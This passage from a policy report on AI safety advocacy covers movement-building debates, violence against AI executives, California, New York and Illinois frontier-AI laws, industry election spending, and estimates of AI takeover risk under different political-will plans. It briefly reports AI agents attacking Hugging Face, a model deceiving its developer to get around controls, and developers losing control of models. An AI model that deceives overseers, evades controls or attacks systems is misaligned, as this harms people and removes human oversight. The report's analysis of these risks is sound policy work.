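Briefings and public campaigns may need each other. A minister who believes a briefing's warning still has to find parliamentary time for a bill and resist companies that oppose it. Some campaigners think that lack of political will is now the main obstacle and that only voters can create it. Others fear that a popular movement would undo what the briefings have achieved.

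### Should there be a mass movement?

Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's American branch, argued for public advocacy in 2023. She said people worried about AI had put nearly all their effort into inside work, such as research, jobs at AI companies and quiet work in government, and had largely neglected public campaigning. She also thought campaigning would help insiders, because companies have little reason to accept outside testers when nobody is pressing them but may welcome them once the public is angry.

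Her model is the animal welfare movement. The Humane League campaigns against the meat company Tyson Foods, while the Good Food Institute praises Tyson for investing in meat grown from cells. The Humane League's campaigns give Tyson a reason to cooperate with the friendlier Good Food Institute.

Anton Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that such a movement would do more harm than good. His first argument is that a movement needs a fixed demand, while useful AI policy keeps changing. Campaigners who had united behind a pause at the level of GPT-4, or a legal threshold based on the computing power used in training, would already be stuck with an outdated goal. They would also struggle to tell whether they were winning, because they could not measure a fall in the risk of extinction. A road safety campaign, by contrast, can count deaths and move from seat belts to speed limits.

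Elmore answers that campaigners only have to supply the law's aim, while experts and legislators work out the details. Leicht replies that politicians can satisfy a vague demand with a rule that looks tough but does little. The American rules on gain-of-function research give him some support, since they became stricter but not reliably clearer.

Leicht also expects other causes to take over the movement, because few people will march about loss of control. Organisers would have to recruit people who are angry about jobs, the environment or technology companies in general, and these larger groups would choose the demands. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, told Transformer that climate activists and AI safety advocates already disagree about basic facts, such as how much water data centres use. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US says his group welcomes people with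 any worry about AI as long as they support its solutions. That rule is sensible for one organisation, but PauseAI US can't impose it on a wider coalition.

Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First thinks Leicht's caution misses how politics works. He told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI in some way and that the organised groups that turn up will decide what is in the law. He argued that if people who worry about extinction stay away, nobody will include their concerns.

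The dispute about astroturfing, or paying for a campaign that is made to look spontaneous, concerns a 2025 Senate vote. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed federal ban on state AI laws. Leicht believes the senators were convinced partly because conservative opposition to the ban looked genuine. Its best-known voices were Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn. If safety funders had spent the previous year building that opposition, supporters of the ban could have dismissed it as bought.

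Some defenders of movement-building answer that a vote counts the same whoever organised the voter. Leicht replies that a politician treats 5,000 protesters as a sample of a much larger mood rather than as 5,000 votes, and that a sample someone has paid to assemble is weak evidence of what anyone else thinks. This is a reason for campaigners to be open about their funding and for politicians to look at independent polls as well as crowds. It is less convincing as a reason to organise nobody, particularly when AI investors are putting large sums into elections.

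Leicht would rather support narrow groups that speak for a real constituency, such as artists worried about copyright or workers worried about automation. His example is Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against AI-generated sexual images of children. Trippenbach and colleagues agree that nobody should build a movement only about AI safety. But they want a broad public movement about everyday harms, which is much closer to what Leicht fears.

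Both sides worry that AI risk will become a partisan issue. Elmore's worst fear is that Donald Trump endorses a pause and his opponents immediately reject it. She thinks AI will become political whatever campaigners do. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, blames a backlash on the sensational warnings of 2023 and 2024, which in his view turned sober people away and made the issue culturally polarised. Such warnings threaten the company he runs, though he also takes the risks seriously. Polarisation among ordinary Americans looks limited so far, since the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), a survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025, did not find AI to be a polarised issue.

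Events since Leicht wrote in September 2025 have weakened his advice more than his reasoning. Popular anger about AI grew in 2026 without much help from safety campaigners, so they can no longer prevent a movement by declining to build one. If they choose to join it, his warnings about vague demands and hidden funding would be useful to them.

### Threats, violence and radical flanks

In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of a reported threat. The alleged source was an activist said to be a senior member of Stop AI, a group that opposes superintelligence. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence.

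Five months later, on 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. He had written online about the danger of extinction from AI and reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack", but many people on social media celebrated it.

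Leicht had predicted that extreme protesters would discredit moderate ones. Researchers call a movement's extreme members its radical flank, and their effect on the moderates can be helpful or harmful. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab cites Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads in 2021 to demand better-insulated homes. The public disliked them, and they said their protests had failed. But according to her organisation's research, they made insulation a much better-known issue, and more moderate groups then used that attention to win changes in policy. She thinks violence is different, because it can discredit everyone in the movement.

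In experiments published in 2022 by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, people who read about an activist group with radical tactics became more supportive of a moderate group in the same movement, because the moderates seemed more reasonable by comparison. Radical demands alone didn't have this effect. The experiments described groups whose differences were easy to see. Leicht accepts that moderates can benefit if the public can clearly tell them apart from the radicals, but he doubts that this would hold for AI, where the same few donors may pay for both the protesters and the policy experts.

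Moderate organisations have tried to distance themselves from violence and lawbreaking. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to lead its public engagement. It parted ways with him little more than two weeks later, after clips spread of him saying that a proper reaction to the AI race would be to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the language. PauseAI bans its members from all illegal activity, including the peaceful civil disobedience that helped earlier movements. But PauseAI has to be easy to join if it wants to grow, and it can't know what everyone who posts on its server is planning.

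## State laws on frontier AI: how concern became binding rules in California, New York and Illinois

ControlAI's briefings won over many British politicians but didn't produce a law. In California, a few advocacy groups came much closer in 2024, when the legislature passed a strict AI safety bill, but the governor vetoed it. He signed a weaker bill a year later, and New York and Illinois adopted their own laws.

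### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the vetoed bill, SB 1047. Its sponsors were the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, Economic Security California Action, and Encode (then called Encode Justice). The bill covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million of computing power to train. According to The American Prospect, this was more than anyone had estimated for an existing model.

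The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would require a developer, before training a model, to publish a safety plan and have a way to shut the model down. The developer would have to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon that the model helped someone make, or a cyberattack by the model that did at least $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. It couldn't release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, it would also have to hire an independent auditor every year.

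Brookings pointed out that AI developers already had a duty of reasonable care under negligence law, so the bill largely clarified what that duty meant. But courts usually apply that duty after someone has been hurt, and an auditor could have found a careless developer before then.

### The campaigns for and against it

Warnings about AI had reached the California legislature by 2024. That year, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for lawmakers, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, opened with a letter in which current and former OpenAI employees mention human extinction. The committee also helped draft the bill and proposed making independent audits compulsory.

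The bill became softer in other ways over the summer. The June version required "reasonable assurance" that a model wouldn't pose an unreasonable risk, and created a state division that would accredit auditors and charge fees. The final version required reasonable care and had no such division, though it kept an oversight board. The amendments dealt with many of Anthropic's objections. The company then wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", and Elon Musk endorsed the bill.

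Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI remained opposed to SB 1047. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up programme Y Combinator hired lobbyists with personal ties to Governor Gavin Newsom. In *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*, the tech industry group Chamber of Progress accused the legislature of passing laws based on "science fiction fantasies".

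Eight Democratic members of Congress from California also asked Newsom to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, criticised it. The American Prospect calculated that three of the eight had received about $4.2 million over their careers from AI companies, AI investors and other software firms, including the firms' employees. But all three represented parts of Silicon Valley, so they might have opposed the bill even without the donations.

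Both sides used polls. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), which the California Chamber of Commerce promoted, found that 46 per cent of likely voters opposed the bill and 28 per cent supported it. In the question, respondents were told that the bill would make "small startup companies" pay tens of millions of dollars if they disobeyed state bureaucrats, although few small start-ups spend $100 million on training a model. In an earlier question, they were told that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in California within five years.

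Two polls commissioned by the bill's sponsors found much more support. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) reports 80 per cent support among American voters and 77 per cent in an earlier Californian poll.

The most trustworthy poll is the one that the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which favours regulation, wrote with Dean Ball, a researcher who was sceptical of regulating AI. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 62 per cent of 1,018 likely Californian voters supported the bill and 25 per cent opposed it. Even among Republicans, 53 per cent were in favour. Voters who heard both sides' arguments therefore tended to support the bill, but AIPI acknowledged that they cared less about AI than about other issues.

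### Why the governor vetoed it

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his message to the state Senate, he agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting (Newsom, 2024). But he objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and size, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous and ignoring them could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to large models even when people used them for basic tasks.

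Senator Wiener's office protested that Newsom, in his veto message, criticized the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. These complaints are compatible, because Newsom wanted rules that depended on how people use a model. But this approach suits harms such as unfair loan decisions better than it suits catastrophes. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous even if people usually use it to write emails. Training cost is a crude sign of such abilities, but a regulator can check it before the model exists.

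It isn't clear how much the lobbying influenced Newsom. His message repeats some of the industry's arguments, but he may have found them convincing. He asked a group of experts, co-led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to propose something better. Fortune (2024) notes that Li had vocally opposed the bill and that her start-up had raised $230 million.

Public support for SB 1047 was probably too shallow to stop Governor Newsom from vetoing it, as it had been when he vetoed the DNA-screening bill in 2021. But the companies that opposed SB 1047 would remember his decision.

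### From the expert report to SB 53

In June 2025 the group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which favoured public disclosure, outside assessment of risks, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Senator Wiener used the report to support a new bill, SB 53, which his office said would turn companies' voluntary safety commitments into legal duties.

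The Senate passed SB 53 by 29 to 8 in its final vote (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto. Earlier drafts would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but the bill's sponsors gave up that requirement (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025).

The table compares SB 1047 with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). The figure for SB 53's maximum fine comes from the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

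| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, costing over $100 million | Those that pass the same number of calculations; most duties apply only if yearly revenue is over $500 million |
| Safety plan | Must be published, followed and good enough to meet a duty of reasonable care | Must be published and followed, but the developer sets the standard |
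| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No requirement |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None; developer describes how it uses outside assessors |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Models used inside the company | Safeguards required before most internal use | Developer sends the state summaries of the risks, usually every three months |
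| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30%, if a violation causes harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation |
| New oversight board | Nine members, including experts in weapons and AI safety | None |

SB 53 kept most of SB 1047's duties to disclose information but dropped most of its duties to meet an outside standard. It also set much lower fines. Under SB 1047, a developer that spent $300 million on computing power to train a model could have been fined $30 million for a first harmful violation and $90 million for each later one. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue for a company large enough to have the full set of duties.

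The definition of an incident also became narrower. SB 1047 would have covered a model doing something nobody had asked for that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. SB 53 covers a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. It also covers harm from a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around its controls. Nobody seems to have been hurt when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so OpenAI probably had to report the attack under SB 53 only if the agents' behaviour counted as that kind of deception.

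Still, SB 53 made it illegal for a large developer to break its own published safety plan or make a misleading statement about following it, which a company's policy could not do. A developer can still weaken its plan, for example by dropping a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The people who wrote and sponsored SB 53 deserve most of the credit for it, because they returned within months of the veto with a bill that addressed Newsom's objections. Organised advocates kept attention on the issue, and the expert report gave Newsom a respectable reason to change his position. There is little sign that voters demanded the law, and no AI disaster had forced lawmakers to act. Lobbying by AI companies probably explains much of what the law leaves out.

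### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act went through a similar process, but it lost its strongest parts after the legislature approved it. The version that passed in June 2025, sponsored by Assembly member Alex Bores, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies and their trade groups lobbied against the bill.

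In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendments removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million. They brought most of the act close to California's SB 53, though New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and created an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the act's start date as 1 January 2027.

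Illinois then went further than California or New York. Its SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California also passed laws on auditing in 2026. Within two years of Newsom's veto of SB 1047, states had begun to adopt one of the main duties the bill would have imposed.

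### Can the states enforce these laws?

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, but it is hard to tell how much it has changed what companies do. According to its text, the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. For them, the main change is that they may no longer stop publishing these frameworks or quietly ignore them. The law probably matters more for developers that had disclosed little.

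California's public records law doesn't cover incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use, or whistleblower reports. This may encourage companies to be frank with the state, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the state responds well. The first anonymised summary of incidents is due in 2027.

The reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates California's response to wildfires and earthquakes. Judging whether a developer has underestimated a model's abilities takes different skills. SB 1047's board would have included specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity and weapons, and the bill's June 2024 version would also have let the state charge developers for oversight. SB 53 provides neither the board nor the fees, so enforcement depends heavily on whether the office and the attorney general can hire people who understand the reports.

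Attorney General Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI shows that he is willing to go to court. But his complaint about the company's answers suggests that even a determined enforcer can struggle to learn what happened inside an AI company. Yearly audits could help if the auditors are competent and independent.

### The industry's election money

In August 2025, before Newsom signed SB 53, opponents of strict AI rules launched a network of super PACs called Leading the Future. Super PACs are American political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The network's main donors included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the network copied a cryptocurrency group that punished hostile candidates and gave money to friendly ones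 in both parties.

Leading the Future chose Bores, who was running for Congress in New York, as its example and spent $8 million against him. Public First, a rival network that wants stricter rules and has received money from Anthropic, spent $15 million to support him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June 2026.

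The result might have frightened other lawmakers away from AI regulation, but it also mobilised the network's opponents. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. In October another major donor, Ron Conway, said he wouldn't give again.

The two largest AI networks then mostly avoided close races. According to an analysis in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), cited by HR NEWS, they put $50.7 million into primaries, and by late October only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

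In November, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future won, compared with 10 of the 17 backed by Public First. These figures are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats. Some of the winners may also go against its funders' wishes. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who later supported state AI rules that the funders oppose. In South Carolina, two industry-linked committees spent $4.8 million on a Republican senator who lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

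The winning candidates backed by Public First include Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), Bores called an alliance with the worst parts of the industry "kryptonite for a campaign".

Voters' anger over data centres was probably more important than money from either network. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits that anger with helping Democrats win control of Congress. In an exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56 per cent of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined two subjects, so the poll doesn't show how many voters were thinking about electricity bills and how many about catastrophes. Some candidates, including William Lawrence, a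 newly elected Democrat from Michigan, campaigned against local data centres and called for a pause in AI development.

### Attempts to override the states

AI companies would rather follow one national standard than many state laws. The simplest way to get one is federal pre-emption, where a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. Matt Schruers, who leads the technology trade group CCIA, argues that conflicting rules are especially expensive for small businesses. CCIA estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast AI spreads.

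In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to reject a proposal that would have blocked state AI laws for ten years without putting much in their place. In Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, a survey of 1,022 voters, 59 per cent opposed the proposal. Republican voters opposed it by 50 to 31 per cent, which gave Republican senators less reason to defend it.

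In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center says a president can't cancel state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026). The pressure may still work, since Colorado replaced its broad AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and Musk's company xAI.

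Congress came closer to a compromise in June 2026 with a draft bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), which they introduced in July as the FRONTIER Act. For three years, it would stop states from adding new duties for AI developers on risk disclosure, independent audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Utah Republican Doug Fiefia objected at a debate that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

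Advocates tried to break up the partnership. The Tech Oversight Project (2026) led more than 40 organisations in a letter urging Trahan to reject any deal covering state laws. It also published a poll of Obernolte's district in which 56 per cent opposed his efforts to weaken California's rules on catastrophic risk. Trahan didn't change course until 19 November, 16 days after her party won the House, when she proposed "floor preemption", under which a federal law would replace weaker state laws but leave stronger ones in place. The timing suggests that the election mattered more than the letter, though the advocates had already told her what to change.

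In early December 2026 the states' laws therefore still stood, and no federal statute overrode them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte. Democrats will have 56 seats in the new Senate, so they will need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Trump could also veto any bill that passes. This makes both a strong federal law and the kind of pre-emption the industry wants unlikely. The states may move faster, because Democrats also won full control of six more state governments.

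### A first step or a substitute?

MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, called SB 53 a small step that "lays a foundation" for later laws. On this view, a weak law creates an office, a set of definitions and a habit of reporting, and lawmakers can add to them once they see what is missing. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that the state may later need rules for smaller companies. The approach can also appeal to Republicans such as Fiefia, who has proposed similar duties in Utah.

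The opposing view is that a weak law uses up political will. Politicians can tell worried voters that they have dealt with the problem, and supporters of the next bill then have to persuade legislators to reopen it. Companies can also present the weak law as the reasonable standard. New York's experience supports this view, because Hochul had a stronger bill on her desk and weakened it to bring it closer to California's law. Newsom's warning about a false sense of security also applies better to a law without audits than to the bill he vetoed.

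Events in 2026 slightly favour the view that weak laws are a first step towards stronger ones. If weak laws had used up the will to regulate, Illinois would have been less likely to pass a stronger one so soon after California and New York. But Illinois has its own legislators and voters, so California's law could have reduced support for regulation in California without affecting Illinois. California's return to auditing is better evidence, but public anger about AI had grown by then and would have made any new law easier to pass.

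The form of any federal law could matter more than either effect. If Congress adopts weak duties and bars states from adding to them, the early laws will have helped set a low national limit. If it adopts the same duties as a minimum, Illinois can keep its audits and other states can copy them.

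## Arguments, expert judgement and a worked estimate for choosing between the two

Supporters of the state AI laws could spend their next dollar on persuading more voters or on helping California hire staff who can judge developers' safety reports. The cases can't show which is better, because nobody can rerun them with the money spent differently. Philosophers, charities and campaigners have offered more general answers, and a simple model helps show when each would be right.

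### Broad and narrow interventions

In *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, the philosopher Beckstead (2013) asked whether people should prepare for particular challenges that humanity will face (targeted, or narrow, work) or strengthen its ability to deal with many possible ones (broad work).

According to the EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions*, an intervention can be broad in the number of paths by which it might help or the number of steps along each path. Promoting peace could lower the risk of catastrophe in many ways, each through a long chain of events. Bed nets save lives by one short path, in which someone hands out a net, a family hangs it up, and the net keeps mosquitoes off.

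Awareness work on a named risk is usually narrow, because a briefing about engineered pandemics does little for any other problem. But it takes many steps to get from a briefing to an enforced rule. Institutional reform may be either broad or narrow:

| | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional reform | Fund a laboratory to test DNA-screening software | Create a parliamentary committee to represent future generations |
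| Awareness work | Brief lawmakers on losing control of AI | Persuade officials to care more about the distant future |

The main argument for broad work is historical. Beckstead imagines someone in 1500 who reads about a telephone in a novel and wants future people to communicate quickly over long distances. Sketching telephones would be a waste of time, and this person would do better to teach or defend science against its religious and political enemies.

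Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to do the most good, similarly argues that a well-meaning person in 1800 would almost certainly have chosen the wrong specific cause, because they knew nothing of game theory, computing or most of modern economics. But they might have guessed correctly that peace, wisdom and cooperative institutions would matter. The essayist Gwern Branwen adds that an Englishman of 1500 who wanted to prevent humanity's destruction would probably have spent his life studying the Devil.

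These examples are a good reason not to guess at the dangers of the year 2300, but they make broad work look easier than it was. Many people in 1500 thought they were improving institutions when they persecuted heretics, so someone who chose broad work could also have chosen badly.

The philosopher Toby Ord replies that earlier centuries are a misleading comparison. Most of today's existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential, comes from technologies developed since about the middle of the twentieth century, so someone who worries about engineered pathogens doesn't have to guess what to study. In his book *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 10 from AI and about 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. Another researcher, Ben Garfinkel, also sees AI as a source of existential risk but put the figure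 much lower, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

Ord's other argument concerns funding, which he estimates is tens of thousands of times greater for broad work than for narrow work on these risks. If each doubling of the money spent on a cause does the same amount of good, an extra dollar does good in inverse proportion to existing spending. A cause with 10,000 times the funding would then have to be 10,000 times as important for an extra dollar to do as much good there.

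This counts against giving more money to schools or general scientific research, which presumably make up much of the broad total, but not against every broad reform. A committee for future generations, for example, is a broad reform that costs very little, and few people are trying to set one up.

### Reforming institutions in general

The *Longtermist institutional reform report* from Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, argues for this kind of neglected broad reform. It gives three groups of reasons why politicians often prefer small benefits now to larger ones later. Some don't know what the long-term effects will be. Others know but don't care enough. Still others know and care, but elections, short budget cycles and the daily news give them incentives not to act.

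Reforms such as a commissioner for future generations deal mainly with the last of these. The first two are about knowledge and motivation, so even institutional reform depends partly on awareness work.

Founders Pledge also argues that institutions can last long enough to affect the distant future. Iceland's parliament, the Althingi, first met in 930 and kept meeting regularly for nearly a thousand years. Al-Azhar University in Cairo has been a centre of Islamic learning since 970. However, these examples leave out the thousands of councils and colleges that disappeared, and an institution that survives can stop pursuing its founders' aims.

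Lasting reforms would be very valuable if anyone could achieve them. Founders Pledge calculates that with a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year, humanity has less than a 37 per cent chance of surviving for 1,000 years. If better institutions halved the yearly risk for the whole period, the chance would rise to about 61 per cent. A campaign that halved the risk for only ten years would barely change the chance of survival. But Founders Pledge admits that it is "very challenging to establish the value" of broad political reform, and it doesn't know how much short-sighted politics harms the future.

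The Effective Institutions Project, a working group on institutional decision-making, tried to identify the institutions most worth improving. It began with a list of 1,207, drew on nominations from 30 experts, cut the list to 77, and wrote profiles of 41. It then built a model with more than 1,700 variables to estimate how much good a large, well-designed philanthropic investment could do at each. The model accounted for how hard the institution would be to influence and whether the same improvement would have happened anyway.

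The group assumed an 8 per cent chance that civilisation would suffer a disaster within a century and never recover. It estimated that work on all 41 institutions could cut this risk by up to 1.2 percentage points, with over 70 per cent of the reduction coming from the top ten. The top ten included OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta, Amazon, the Executive Office of the US President, the National Security Council and Congress.

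The group was right to ask readers not to take its numbers literally. The 8 per cent came from looking over other people's estimates, and the whole project took 250 to 300 hours. The idea that a few institutions matter far more than the rest is more believable than any single figure, and it favours targeted reform over improving decisions everywhere. But the ranking is a weak guide to which institutions those are. Neither Anthropic nor any American state was among the group's top institutions, yet rivals soon copied Anthropic's scaling policy, and California passed one of the main laws on frontier AI.

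The ranking also leaves the choice of method open, since it covers changes to an institution's aims, which may depend on persuading its leaders.

### Is political will the bottleneck?

Campaigners who see a lack of political will as the main obstacle argue that companies and governments are ignoring cheap measures that experts already know about, so finding more would help little. In their view, the first task is to convince between 100 and 1,000 people with power over AI that the danger is real.

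Company ratings give this some support. When SaferAI, a non-profit, rated AI companies' risk management, Anthropic scored highest, at 35 per cent. A company willing to copy every good practice its rivals used would have scored 59 per cent. The remaining gap, from 59 to 100, is larger, and closing it would take practices that none of the companies used.

The safety researcher Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, tried to estimate what political will is worth. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers didn't intend. He describes five plans, which need less and less will:

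- Under Plan A, strong international cooperation gives researchers about ten years for safety work.
- Under Plan B, the US government secures one to three years.
- Under Plan C, the leading AI company spends its lead of two to nine months on safety.
- Under Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power.
- Under Plan E, almost nobody makes a serious effort.

Greenblatt first put the chance of an AI takeover at about 7 per cent under Plan A, 45 per cent under Plan D and 75 per cent under Plan E. Campaigners treat Plan D as roughly today's world, so they see the 38-percentage-point difference between Plans D and A as the benefit of winning political will. But in 2026 Greenblatt raised his figure for Plan A to about 19 per cent, which reduces the difference to 26 points. On these numbers, a campaign that made Plan A one percentage point more likely, in a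 world otherwise headed for Plan D, would lower the risk of takeover by about a quarter of a percentage point.

In his revision, Greenblatt also thinks that a nearly ideal version of Plan A would carry a risk of roughly 10 per cent, about half that of a more realistic version. The capacity to carry out the agreement well could therefore reduce the risk by another nine or ten percentage points. Campaigners answer that an agreement with deep support will be carried out better. That is partly true, since a determined government can pay for good staff. But the 2025 pause on gain-of-function research had a president's full support, and agencies still struggled to say which experiments it covered.

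These figures are all one researcher's judgement, and he didn't use them to argue for campaigning. In 2025 he advised concentrating on improving Plans C and D, where the leaders and staff of AI companies matter most. He saw raising political will as the priority mainly for Plan E.

Plan A is also a large institutional reform. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a detailed scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Rodriguez and Cox describe the scenario's core as a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI systems would rapidly build better versions of themselves. Fear might lead both governments to negotiate, but verifying the deal would require inspectors and technical methods that each side trusts.

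Sceptics of early regulation worry that frightened governments will adopt bad rules and then keep them. The weight this worry deserves depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who puts the chance near 50 per cent should accept a clumsy rule that someone who puts it at 1 per cent would reject. Alarm can also backfire if campaigners have no specific request to make, as when fear of AI helped motivate OpenAI's founders. This is less of a problem now that campaigners have bills to support.

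The objection that political will may arrive by itself after an accident is harder to answer. Progress would then depend on whether anyone had a workable rule ready and the staff to apply it. The laboratory accidents of 2014 and the AI break-ins of 2026 both prompted powerful people to respond quickly, which favours preparing institutions in advance. Campaigners reply that officials must already understand a danger to recognise an accident as a sign of it. If they are right, some awareness work must also come before the accident, though mainly with the officials who would have to respond.

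Campaigners may also underestimate how worried some officials already are. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports on a security think tank's 2026 survey of national security practitioners. In the survey, 61 per cent thought the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe had reached the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. They answered before that year's incidents in which developers lost control of their models. People who choose to answer a survey on AI may be unusually interested in it, but the result suggests that many in this group accept the danger and either can't act on it or think something else matters more.

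### Counting researchers and advocates

Part of the case for more advocacy is that it is neglected. In 2025 an American advocate counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates in US AI governance, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He used job titles on public websites, divided managers' time between the two groups, and did not publish his list.

Some simple changes to the method alter the ratio, but it would take a much bigger error to reverse it. He left out the ten people at his own organisation, which was running out of money. If all ten count as advocates, the ratio falls to 3.1. He also left out 22 people at a group that forecasts AI trends. If they count as researchers and the ten are still left out, the ratio rises to 4.0. Researchers also sometimes brief officials. If they spend a tenth of their time on this and are half as effective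 as professionals, the ratio is about 2.8.

The advocate argues that the ratio is wrong because governance research does good only by making advocates more effective, and a small team of advocates can't use much of it. He compares the field to a building site with one carpenter and five surveyors, where a surveyor would help most by learning carpentry.

The comparison is fair for papers that nobody in government reads, but some research reaches decision-makers without an advocate. Anthropic took the idea of a scaling policy from researchers, and experts Governor Newsom consulted supplied much of the reasoning behind SB 53. A better ratio would also depend on which researchers changed jobs, since people who enjoy working alone on difficult papers may be poor lobbyists.

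Other counts suggest that AI safety is neglected internationally. In 2025 the field had about 45 organisations and 500 people doing non-technical work. By comparison, the UN's climate convention had admitted 3,907 non-governmental organisations as observers by the end of that year, although these include industry groups. Campaigners searched 1,534 submissions to a UN dialogue on AI governance and found that fewer than 1 per cent discussed existential risk, though a broader search found that about 7 per cent raised something like loss of control.

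A neglected activity isn't always a promising one. Few organisations mention extinction to the UN, perhaps because most haven't thought of it, in which case the next submission could stand out. Or they may have tried it in private and found that diplomats stopped listening. The American figures are out of date because groups on both sides spent heavily on the 2026 elections.

The claim about political will and the count of researchers both compare advocacy with research, not with reform. Someone who negotiates the text of a bill would count as an advocate, although that work is reform. The count also excludes government employees, including those who would enforce the bill. A donor therefore can't decide from these figures alone whether to fund a campaign or the training of inspectors.

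### What experts chose

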